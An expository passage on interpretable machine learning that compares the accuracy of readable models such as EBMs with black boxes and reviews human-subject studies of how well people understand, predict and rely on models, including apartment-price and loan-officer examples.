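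In some applications the difference in accuracy is negligible. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an EBM with nine alternatives. In the main comparison, the EBM scored 0.8430 on the study's accuracy measure, and the leading black boxes scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The EBM made predictions for 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL, a large model pretrained on tables, took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM even ranks better on average than XGBoost, a popular black box made of many trees, across a collection of datasets where the task is to predict a quantity.

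A broader and more carefully curated comparison is less favourable. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) aimed to measure each model at its best on 51 datasets, which they selected by hand from 1,053. They rated the models with Elo, the system used for chess players, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Model, tuned and blended | Elo rating | Average shortfall from the best model |
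|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network (top-rated) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |

Given these ratings, the top network should beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets, and the EBM should beat the linear model on about 90%. Elo ignores the size of each win, so the last column shows how much lower the best model's error was than the listed model's, averaged across datasets. The EBM's gap is about half the linear model's. A bank deciding on thousands of loans would notice the EBM's gap, but might accept it in return for a model that its staff can check.

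The EBM's rating also comes from a weighted blend of several tuned versions, which is harder to inspect than a single model. The best single version had a rating of 1236.

Black boxes have improved since then. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports tests on 142 datasets, and pretrained models for tables clearly beat all the others on half of them. Tuned trees and neural networks still did better on datasets with more than 100,000 training records, and where a model had to predict for new groups, such as a hospital absent from its training data. The only readable model tested was linear or logistic regression, so these tests do not measure how far an EBM now trails the best models.

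Most of the good results on accuracy are for EBMs, which are the hardest of the readable models to understand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable models on 216 datasets. EBMs were the most accurate at predicting quantities, with decision trees and linear models well behind. At choosing between two classes, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the other models overlapped, including small trees built by an optimal search. A bank that only needs to approve or refuse loans may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing a small tree over an EBM, but the loss could be considerable if the bank wants to predict how much money it will lose.

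There is good evidence that very short models can work well on particular problems. Rudin reports that the Florida rule list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison shows that a few rules can replace that product, not that they can match the best machine learning. As evidence that they can, she cites other studies in which readable models and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated newer additive models, and Billa and colleagues consider the results strong evidence against a general trade-off. A gap in accuracy between simple and complex models is most likely to matter with very large datasets, many interacting features, or raw text and images, where a single pixel means too little for a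 rule to use.

### What the formulas assume about readers

RiskSLIM and CORELS penalise size because it is easy to count. Neither method tests the assumption that a loan officer will find a smaller model easier to use. Rudin supports sparsity with the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once. This is a reasonable argument against a table with 50 rows, but it doesn't show that an officer will understand one with four rows, or realise that the points reflect correlations rather than causes.

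Monotonicity has the same problem. The bank could constrain the curve for late payments so that another late payment never lowers the predicted risk. The graph would then match what most officers expect, and they might trust it more for that reason, whether or not it helped them recognise a bad prediction.

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim asked whether all models in the families researchers call interpretable are equally interpretable. Nine years later, Billa and colleagues still had no common scale for interpretability. They counted non-zero weights in linear models and nodes in trees, and treated the counts as limits on the mental effort needed to understand a model. They chose these measures because people's judgements are subjective and hard to standardise across model types. That is a fair reason in a study with more than 700,000 training runs, but it means their comparison includes no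 evidence about the people who read the models.

Additive models can be hard to read despite their reputation for being readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the contour plots learned by EBMs and similar models are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each pair of features to one smooth hump. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. A smooth hump is easier to describe than a jagged surface, but practitioners would have to try both to show whether it is also easier to use.

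Faithfulness doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful to people either. A points table printed in a language the officer can't read would still describe the model perfectly. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, now state that faithfulness alone is insufficient, because an explanation can be correct but too coarse to give any insight. They also define interpretable models as having "human-scale complexity", and finding the limits of that scale requires testing models with people.

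### Readable models for text and images

Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that many modern models, including large language models, have no known form that is interpretable by construction. Some researchers are trying to build versions that are partly interpretable.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The researchers forced most of a network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to zero during training, then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still perform a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predict text about equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which shows that the network depended on it. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters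 in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in an ordinary network.

This is useful progress for researchers who study the insides of networks. But circuit size, like the number of rows in a points table, is an indirect measure of readability, and a small circuit for a simple task is still far from a language model that a loan officer could read.

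One approach for images is the concept bottleneck. The network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then chooses the species from those concepts alone. A user can easily follow the second step, but this is of little help if the concept labelled "wing colour" actually represents something else. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis in which the learned concepts did not correspond to the real ones.

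Another approach uses prototypes, small pieces of training images that the network treats as typical of a class. Rudin helped to develop ProtoPNet, which works as follows:

1. During training, the network selects prototypes for each class, for example the head of a clay-colored sparrow.
2. For a new photograph, it finds the region most similar to each prototype and calculates a similarity score.
3. It adds up the weighted scores for each species and picks the highest total.

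The network computes its prediction from the prototypes and scores, so they explain it faithfully, as a points table does. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they come from. ProtoTree, a related model, arranges its prototypes as questions in a decision tree.

Kim and colleagues tested both models on people in 19 online studies with 950 participants. The studies also covered BagNet, a third network that is interpretable by construction, and GradCAM, a post-hoc method. BagNet and GradCAM both produce heatmaps of the image regions that support a prediction. The complete prototype models were too complex for laypeople. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species and uses ten of them to explain one prediction, and ProtoTree has 511 questions. The researchers therefore simplified both, and for ProtoTree they asked participants to answer only the last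 two questions on a path.

In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a model's prediction and explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 73% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions but also 54% of its wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they accepted 66% of the correct predictions and 63% of the wrong ones, so the explanations hardly helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

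In a harder task, participants had to pick the correct species from four options, each with an explanation but no species name. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25%. They did best with the post-hoc heatmaps, at 71.2%, but when the black box behind the heatmaps was wrong, their success fell to 26.4%. The heatmaps may mostly have revealed which species the network had chosen. The set-up also differed between methods, so the ranking is less reliable than the general finding that people struggled.

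People had trouble with ProtoTree's image matches rather than its tree structure. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, but their judgements of whether two image patches looked alike had almost no relation to the model's (a correlation of 0.06). The explanation accurately shows which patches the model matched, but people often can't see the resemblance.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this experiment for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine-grained scales and for hiding the scores that the model uses. The first criticism casts more doubt on the similarity ratings than on the choice between four species. Showing the scores would have made that choice easier, but partly by revealing the model's answer. Kim and colleagues add that each study had only 50 participants and that the studies did not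 resemble real use by bird experts.

Participants still liked having explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be, on average, 6.2% more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

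## What makes a model easy for people to follow

Researchers can use a simulation task to test whether a loan officer can follow a points table. The officer has to predict the table's decision, regardless of their own opinion of the applicant. If the table would wrongly refuse a good applicant, "refuse" is the correct answer.

When the output is a class, such as approve or refuse, the error is the share of cases in which the person gets the model's output wrong:

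error = (number of cases where *u*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / (number of cases)

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output for case *x*, and *u*(*x*) is what the person expects that output to be. If the model outputs a quantity, such as a price, researchers can instead average the distance between *f*(*x*) and *u*(*x*).

When people are shown a surrogate, their predictions can match the surrogate or the black box behind it, as Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) point out in *Rules or Weights?*. The bank's tree matches its network for 92% of applicants, so an officer who predicts the tree perfectly still mispredicts the network for the other 8%. The error rate also needs a baseline, as fidelity does, because an officer who always answered "approve" would be wrong about the network for only 15% of applicants.

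The counterfactual task is a harder version in which people say how a change to the case would affect the output. A refused applicant has to do something similar to work out what to change before reapplying.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used simulation tasks to compare several kinds of complexity in decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. Unlike in a rule list, the order doesn't matter, so the reader scans for whichever rule applies.

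The researchers wrote the rules by hand and made them about imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Under one rule, an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the day is rainy. Half the experiments were about recipes and half about medicines, where a mistake would seem more serious, but the logic was the same in both. Participants predicted the model's recommendation, checked whether a suggestion matched it, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would make a suggestion right or wrong.

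Lage and colleagues varied three things:

- **Model size.** The set had 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 items in each rule's output.
- **New concepts.** The rules reused 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions. Some sets gave each combination a name and defined it separately, while others spelled it out inside the rules. A bank might define "overstretched" as having high debt payments and little savings, and then use that word in its rules.
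- **Repetition.** The conditions that applied to the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the set.

The researchers recruited 900 people online and asked them to put accuracy first and speed second. The table gives the estimated change in how long people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the decision set | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
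| One more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

New concepts slowed people the most, followed by size. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. Lage and colleagues write that size had a significant effect only for recipes, but the p-values they report suggest the effect was significant for medicines instead.

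None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to be accurate, so people took longer when a task was harder instead of making more mistakes. In experiments on housing prices that they cite, people were less accurate at predicting the outputs of longer models. A loan officer with a queue of applications may not take the extra twenty seconds, and may make more mistakes as a result.

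The design of the experiments weakens the ranking. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer account of the same experiments, explains that participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skip most of the extra rules. Some of the difficulty of new concepts may therefore come from having to do more steps. The comparison between named and spelled-out concepts is less affected by this problem, and its result surprised the researchers, who had expected names to help. They suggest that separate definitions make a set harder to scan, and that familiar concepts might give a different result. For example, an officer who used the word "overstretched" every day would not need to look it up.

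Only 367 of the 900 participants remained in the analysis, mostly because the others failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who were already comfortable with logical rules. For these people at least, a penalty that counts only rules, like the one in CORELS, would leave out much of what makes a model slow to use.

### Whether shorter models are easier

Some direct evidence favours short models. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) gave 70 undergraduates a survey in which they used rules built from credit-card data to predict a model's output for two cases. With the paper's compact rules, they took less than half as long as with rules from two older methods, and their accuracy was among the highest. The compact rules can also list several values in one condition, so the notation, and not just the length, may have helped.

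Other evidence seems to favour larger models, but it is hard to use. Lage and colleagues cite three studies for the claim that larger models can be more interpretable. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) cites one of these, by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), for the opposite claim, that people understand a model less as it becomes more complex. Another, by Kulesza and colleagues, was a qualitative study of a recommender system, which found that complete explanations were important for building an accurate picture of how the system worked.

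These results could all be right because they concern different things. Response times measure only how long a rule takes to apply. A long rule can take more time to apply than a short one, yet the reader can still learn more about the model from it. It may also seem more plausible because it includes more reasons, whether or not the reader can apply it correctly.

*Human knowledge models* proposes that people can work out a model quickly in their heads only if it has at most four yes-or-no features, each used once, and at most four operations. Ordinary linear regression doesn't qualify because it requires multiplying decimals. The bank's points table has four yes-or-no features and nearly qualifies, but it gives late payments double weight. The limit draws on psychological research into memory and mental arithmetic. It matters less to an officer who has the table on the desk.

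A fixed limit may also suit some problems better than others. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage et al. used people's performance to guide the search for a model, instead of relying only on a count such as the number of features. They found that different measures of simplicity tended to suit people on different datasets.

### Rules or weights

Earlier studies disagree about whether people understand rules or weighted sums better. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested both on 340 participants, using data on wine quality and on whether mushrooms are edible. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network on six features, then approximated it with a decision tree and with a linear model. Participants saw the tree, the linear weights or both, and did prediction and counterfactual tasks.

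Neither weights nor trees were better overall. Weights helped most for wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most for mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People predicted less accurately when they had to remember the tree than when they could see it, but having to remember the weights did not make them less accurate. With both forms, people were worse at changing an output than at predicting it.

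Some of the reasons came from a preliminary study in which 24 students thought aloud while they did the tasks. Some of them multiplied each weight by the feature's value but rounded heavily and ignored small contributions. Others skipped the arithmetic and noted only which features were high and which way they pushed the output. These shortcuts work well when most of the features point the same way. Bin Rawshan and colleagues measure how clear-cut a case is with

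*e* = |Σ *wᵣxᵣ*| / Σ |*wᵣxᵣ*|

where *wᵣ* is the weight of feature *r* and *xᵣ* is its value. If two features contribute +3 and +2, *e* is 5/5, or 1. If they contribute +3 and −2, *e* is 1/5, or 0.2. In the researchers' computer simulation of a reader, a low *e* leads to slower answers and more mistakes. One student found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero. At the bank, this would make borderline applicants the hardest to read from the weights, and those are the applicants for whom the officer's judgement is most likely to matter.

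Students traced the path from the top when they could see the decision tree, much as its designers would expect, but sometimes misremembered a feature or threshold when they couldn't. To change an output, some always altered the feature in the top question, while others altered the last feature on the path. Some repeated a change from an earlier case, which the later analysis found was the least effective strategy.

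In both forms, participants read a surrogate model to predict a neural network's output. Their mistakes therefore came both from misreading the surrogate and from the surrogate not matching the network. Some of the advantage of weights for wine may come from a linear model fitting that network better.

### Readable models against black boxes

Rudin's case for readable models implies that people should understand them better than black boxes. Bell and colleagues tested this with 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing. The school workers used systems that predict whether a student will fail the final year. The property workers used systems that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each field had four systems:

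- a decision tree, with its diagram;
- a linear model, with its formula and cut-off;
- a black box that combines many trees, with no further explanation;
- the same black box with scores from SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how far each feature pushed a particular output up or down.

For all four systems, participants also saw each feature's overall importance. Each participant used one readable system and one black box, in random order. With each system, they predicted the output for one student or house, then looked at a different student or house and named the system's most important feature overall.

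Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the readable systems and the black boxes on either task in either field. The p-value for predicting outputs was 0.30 in each field. For naming the top feature, it was 0.09 among school workers and 0.11 among property workers.

School workers predicted outputs best with the plain black box, and property workers with the black box plus SHAP. The linear formula was relatively poor for predicting outputs but worked well for naming the top feature. The tree was the worst for naming the top feature in both fields.

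Many readers of the tree chose the feature in the top question or at the end of a branch as the most important, even though the overview had told them how important each feature was. Of the 76 property workers who used the tree, 30 named the size of the living area, 24 the size above ground, 20 the house grade and 2 the view. Only one answer could be right, so at least 46 were wrong. The error is understandable because the top question applies to every case, but a feature that appears in several lower questions can matter more in total. An officer who made the same mistake could tell applicants to work on the wrong thing.

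This is good evidence that seeing a tree diagram isn't enough for people to understand a model, but weaker evidence that black boxes are equally easy to understand. Each person predicted only one output per system, which is a rough measure of understanding, and failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The naming task also confused people because it showed them a single student or house but asked about the system as a whole, and some answered about the single case. Bell and colleagues accept that the scores are probably too low as a result. The confusion may not have lowered the SHAP scores, because the top feature for a single case was almost always the top feature overall.

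The list of important features matters more, because it gave participants who used the plain black box a short summary of what drove its predictions. In the school data, 284 of the 320 answers named the first-year grade as the top feature. A teacher who knows that earlier grades are important can guess the output of almost any accurate model without a tree or a formula. The experiment therefore suggests that adding a diagram or a formula to a short summary may not help. It does not test a readable model against a black box that people know nothing about.

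Participants in both fields also rated the readable systems as significantly more confusing. Bell and colleagues report this in their results, but later write that none of their four measures differed. They suspect that the extra information overloaded people. Among school workers, those who felt confused were much worse at predicting outputs, except with the plain black box. Only 14 people were in that last group, and some people may have felt confused because they found the task hard, rather than found it hard because they were confused. If overload is the explanation, people benefit when what they have to read is simple, which may have little to do with the form of the model.

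### Predicting a model without seeing it

People can sometimes predict what a very complicated model will do by doing its task themselves. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that this works when an algorithm is available, meaning its concept comes readily to mind; compact, meaning the concept forms a single idea; and aligned, meaning the algorithm applies the concept as the person would.

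They tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms that rank political posts on social media. Each participant saw posts that one algorithm had ranked near the top and others that it had ranked near the bottom, but no description of the algorithm. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. These are some of the algorithms:

| Ranked by | Comes to mind | Single idea | Applied as people would |
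|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing quality, as rated by a large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commas as a share of punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of likes, with random noise added | Yes | Yes | No |

Participants correctly predicted what an algorithm would do 85% of the time when it met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it didn't, where guessing would give 50%. The least predictable algorithm that met all three reached 79.6%, while the most predictable of the rest reached 61.6%. Meeting only one or two of the conditions brought no significant benefit. Participants were far better at predicting a deep network that detects severe toxicity than at predicting a simple count of first-person pronouns.

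Popowski and colleagues decided themselves which algorithms met each condition, and they asked only about posts that the algorithm had ranked very high or very low, which made the task easier. Still, the large gap and large sample are convincing evidence that a model's computational complexity is not the same as how hard it is for people to predict.

However, we can learn little about readable models from this result, because nobody could read the algorithms. Someone who knew that a feed ranked posts by commas could count the commas. The pronoun count was hard to discover, but bank officers who are given the points table don't have to discover how their model works.

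People can also predict a model's output without understanding how it works. About 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time, even though their descriptions of the algorithm had little or nothing to do with how it worked. One of them scored 87% by putting the post with fewer words on top, although the algorithm used likes, retweets and views. A high simulation score alone therefore doesn't show that someone understands the model.

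Someone who predicts a toxicity detector's output by judging the toxicity of each post will be wrong whenever the detector disagrees with that judgement, which is when a warning of a possible mistake would be most useful. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that noticing errors often requires knowing how an algorithm works inside.

### Whether the features mean anything

Familiarity matters for features as well as for whole models. When Bell and colleagues first trained their housing models, the most important features were always postal codes. They removed these, partly because people who didn't know the area couldn't have applied their expertise, and partly because postal codes are closely linked to race. The tree and formula they tested were therefore easier to understand than the ones their algorithms had originally produced, a change that penalizing the number of features would not have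 made.

People in Kim and colleagues' studies of image models could rarely see the resemblances that ProtoTree relied on. Yet in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, participants who saw the explanations correctly predicted 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions. People can apparently follow how a prototype network uses its evidence without seeing why two image patches count as similar. But the participants predicted only 49% of the decisions of ProtoPool, a network in which one prototype can belong to several classes. The form of the model can therefore make a large difference, even between networks whose explanations all use prototypes.

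Several experiments deliberately removed the meaning of the features or outputs. Lage and colleagues built their tasks around aliens, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues, in their preliminary study, replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2". This is a sensible way to separate how well people read a model from what they already know, but it leaves out a major reason for wanting a readable model. As Lage and colleagues point out, an expert can combine the model's logic with their own knowledge and notice when the model relies on something irrelevant.

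### From predicting the model to making a decision

An officer at work sees the model's output on the screen and has to decide whether to accept it, not predict what it will be. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from prediction tasks carry over to these decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

The researchers showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and a simulated AI system that classified each plate by whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients. The system was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of plates it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it recognised. In the simulation task, 183 people predicted what the system would decide. In the decision task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both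 the system's recommendation and its explanations.

| Result | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation task, correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task, correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task, correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people in the simulation task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people in the decision task | 37% | 63% |

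Neither the results of the simulation task nor people's preferences predicted which explanation would better help people reject bad advice. In the decision task, most people preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, although it made them more likely to accept the system's mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People have to study the explanation to predict a system's output, but when making a decision they can glance at the recommendation and move on. A small follow-up study supports this. Of 11 people who did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the simulation task. Talking through the explanations may have made them pay closer attention. The students who described their strategies to Bin Rawshan and colleagues were also thinking aloud, so they may have read the trees and weights more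 carefully than a busy officer would.

Buçinca and colleagues compared only two explanations, neither of which was a simple model, and used different people for the two tasks. In the decision task, the explanations led to similar results overall and differed only when the system was wrong. The main results held when they repeated both experiments. Success on a simulation task therefore cannot be assumed to carry over to decisions, though the study doesn't show how often it fails to.

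In the studies of decision sets, trees, weights and feeds, researchers asked people to work out what a model would do, so the results are best treated as evidence of what people can understand when they pay attention. If people misidentify a tree's most important feature even when they are paying attention, a busy officer is unlikely to do better. The officer may also not look at a tree that people in a study read correctly. An officer who can't predict the model at all might still make good decisions with its score, if the score is reliable and the officer has another way to recognise a bad one.

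## Whether seeing inside a model improves decisions

A fair test of whether seeing inside a model helps people gives everyone the same outputs and varies only how much of the model's workings they can see. If a bank replaced its neural network with a points table and its officers began to make better decisions, they might have improved because they could read the table or because it predicted defaults more accurately. Several experiments separate these two explanations, and some of the results surprised the researchers.

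### Measuring how far people follow a model

When a model predicts a quantity, such as a price, the simplest measure of reliance is deviation, the distance between the model's prediction *m* and the person's final estimate *u*₂:

deviation = |*m* − *u*₂|

A small deviation can mean that the model persuaded the person, or that the person would have given much the same answer without it. To tell these apart, researchers also ask for an estimate *u*₁ before the person sees the prediction, and calculate the weight of advice:

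weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

The weight of advice is 0 if the person keeps the original estimate, 0.5 if they move halfway to the model's prediction and 1 if they adopt it. Suppose a model values an apartment at $1.1 million. One buyer guesses $900,000 and then moves to $1 million, while another guesses $1 million and stays there. Both final estimates deviate from the model's prediction by $100,000, but the weight of advice is 0.5 for the first buyer and 0 for the second.

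Neither number measures whether following the model was sensible. Overreliance means following a model's output when the available information gives reason not to. For yes-or-no outputs, researchers often use a simpler count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. This definition is easy to apply but a little harsh, because an officer who accepts a wrong score when an applicant's file looks ordinary has made a mistake but hasn't necessarily been careless.

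### Four experiments with apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) is the most thorough test of whether seeing inside a model improves decisions. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City had sold for, with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The researchers varied whether the model used two of these features or all eight, and whether people could see its coefficients, the amounts that each feature adds to the price. The two-feature model was

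price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers kept the same amounts for bathrooms and floor area when they built the eight-feature model. For the main comparison, they chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed only in how the screen presented the model. Another group had no model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and saw what each had really sold for. They then went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The experiment therefore combined a simulation task and a decision task. These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments:

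| Model on the screen | Error in predicting the model | Deviation from the model | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

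As the researchers had expected, people were much better at predicting the output of the visible two-feature model than that of any other model. This supports using fewer features, but only when people can see the coefficients. People who saw all eight coefficients were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw none.

The advantage did not carry over to people's own estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped, because the models were more accurate than the people using them. In an analysis in the 2018 version, people who could see the coefficients of either model gave estimates about $12,000 further from the model's than people who couldn't. The difference was statistically significant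 but small, about 1% of the average selling price of $1.2 million.

Having a model cut people's average error by about $94,000, but making it readable brought no further improvement. Of the four groups that had a model, the one with eight visible coefficients had the largest error, though only by about $15,000. The researchers made that comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they had registered in advance.

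### Noticing the model's mistakes

A small average difference might not matter if seeing inside a model helped people recognise its worst predictions. The last two apartments tested this because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the models added a large sum for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

The researchers invented one of these apartments, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. Nobody can know its real price, but two extra bathrooms in a small one-bedroom apartment would hardly add $700,000. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The researchers' intuition was that seeing the coefficients would help, though they had not registered a prediction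 about the direction.

The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for about $649,000. The models valued it at $1.1 million to $1.2 million. People who saw a model's coefficients estimated the price less accurately than people who had a model but didn't see its coefficients, and people with no model were the most accurate. However, the groups did not differ significantly on the measure of deviation for this apartment, so the evidence from the three-bathroom apartment is more consistent.

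A second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The main results were the same. People found the visible two-feature model easiest to predict, did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, and corrected less of the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment when they could see the coefficients.

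People's reported confidence in the models was a poor guide to how they used them. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

### Why visible coefficients might hide a mistake

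In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw any model. They then went through the apartments again, this time with the model's predictions, and revised their estimates. Seeing inside the model no longer had a significant effect on how well people corrected its mistakes (p = 0.847 for the apartment with three bathrooms). On ordinary apartments, people also did not give significantly different weight to the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.205). Another group saw the hidden model's predictions labelled as a human expert's and gave them about the same weight.

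A pilot study had shown why participants needed to make all their guesses before seeing the model. When they saw the model after each guess, those with the visible two-feature model soon began to guess closer to its predictions, even before seeing the prediction for each new apartment. They had apparently learned how much the model added to the price for each bathroom and square foot. This teaches people something useful about the prices of ordinary apartments, but it could also lead them to repeat the model's mistake on an apartment with too many bathrooms.

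Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons why the harm disappeared. One is information overload. Visible coefficients put more numbers on the screen, which may have led people to overlook the odd layout. In the third experiment, people had already studied each apartment on its own. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the earlier experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction while they gave their own estimate. People with hidden coefficients guessed too low a prediction for the odd apartments, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the layout. Staying close to that low guess may have improved their own estimates.

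The fourth experiment was designed to separate the two. Its 800 participants did not guess the model's prediction, so they could not anchor on that guess. All of them used the two-feature model, some with its coefficients visible and others with them hidden. For two unusual apartments, half the participants saw a warning that pointed out the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives the participants' average estimates.

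| Apartment | Model's price | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who could see the coefficients gave estimates about $110,000 higher than people who couldn't, which put them closer to the model's mistaken estimate. With the warning, the difference was no longer significant for either apartment, so anchoring on a guess of the model's output can't be the whole explanation. The warning's effect is consistent with people having missed the layout because they had too much to look at.

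This is good evidence for overload but not proof. The researchers did not record where people looked, and everyone who got the warning was told to take the layout into account, which might have closed the gap whatever its cause. Perhaps the formula instead made the price look justified, since anyone could see that three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to more than a million dollars. The third experiment counts somewhat against this. If people had found the formula persuasive, it should have pulled them towards the wrong price there too, even after they had made their own estimates.

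The warning also depended on somebody knowing which apartments were odd. The researchers knew because they had read the coefficients, seen how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, and looked for an apartment that the model would misprice as a result. The formula therefore helped people search for a fault, even though it hindered those who were trying to price an apartment.

The experiments tested one simple type of model on one kind of decision, and none of the participants were experts. Participants also knew six things about each apartment that the two-feature model did not use, so they may have considered it crude. Decision researchers call this gap between what a person knows and what a model uses the broken-leg problem. A model may predict very well how often someone goes to the cinema, but you should override it if you know that the person has just broken a leg. Loan officers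 often have similar knowledge, from a letter or conversation that is not in the model's data, so this part of the design is more realistic than it may seem.

### A better average with fewer mistakes caught

Average accuracy can rise while people become worse at catching mistakes. In an invented example, a bank's model gives a yes-or-no output for each of 100 applicants and is right for 80 of them. When officers can't see inside the model, they accept 90% of its right outputs and 80% of its wrong ones. When they can, they find it more convincing and accept 95% of both. Rejecting an output means choosing the opposite answer, so correct decisions rise from 76 to 77, while the number of wrong outputs that officers reject falls from 4 to 1.

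| | Hidden model | Visible model |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 4 = 76 | 76 + 1 = 77 |

In general, if the model is right in a share *p* of cases, and people accept a share *a* of its right outputs and a share *b* of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

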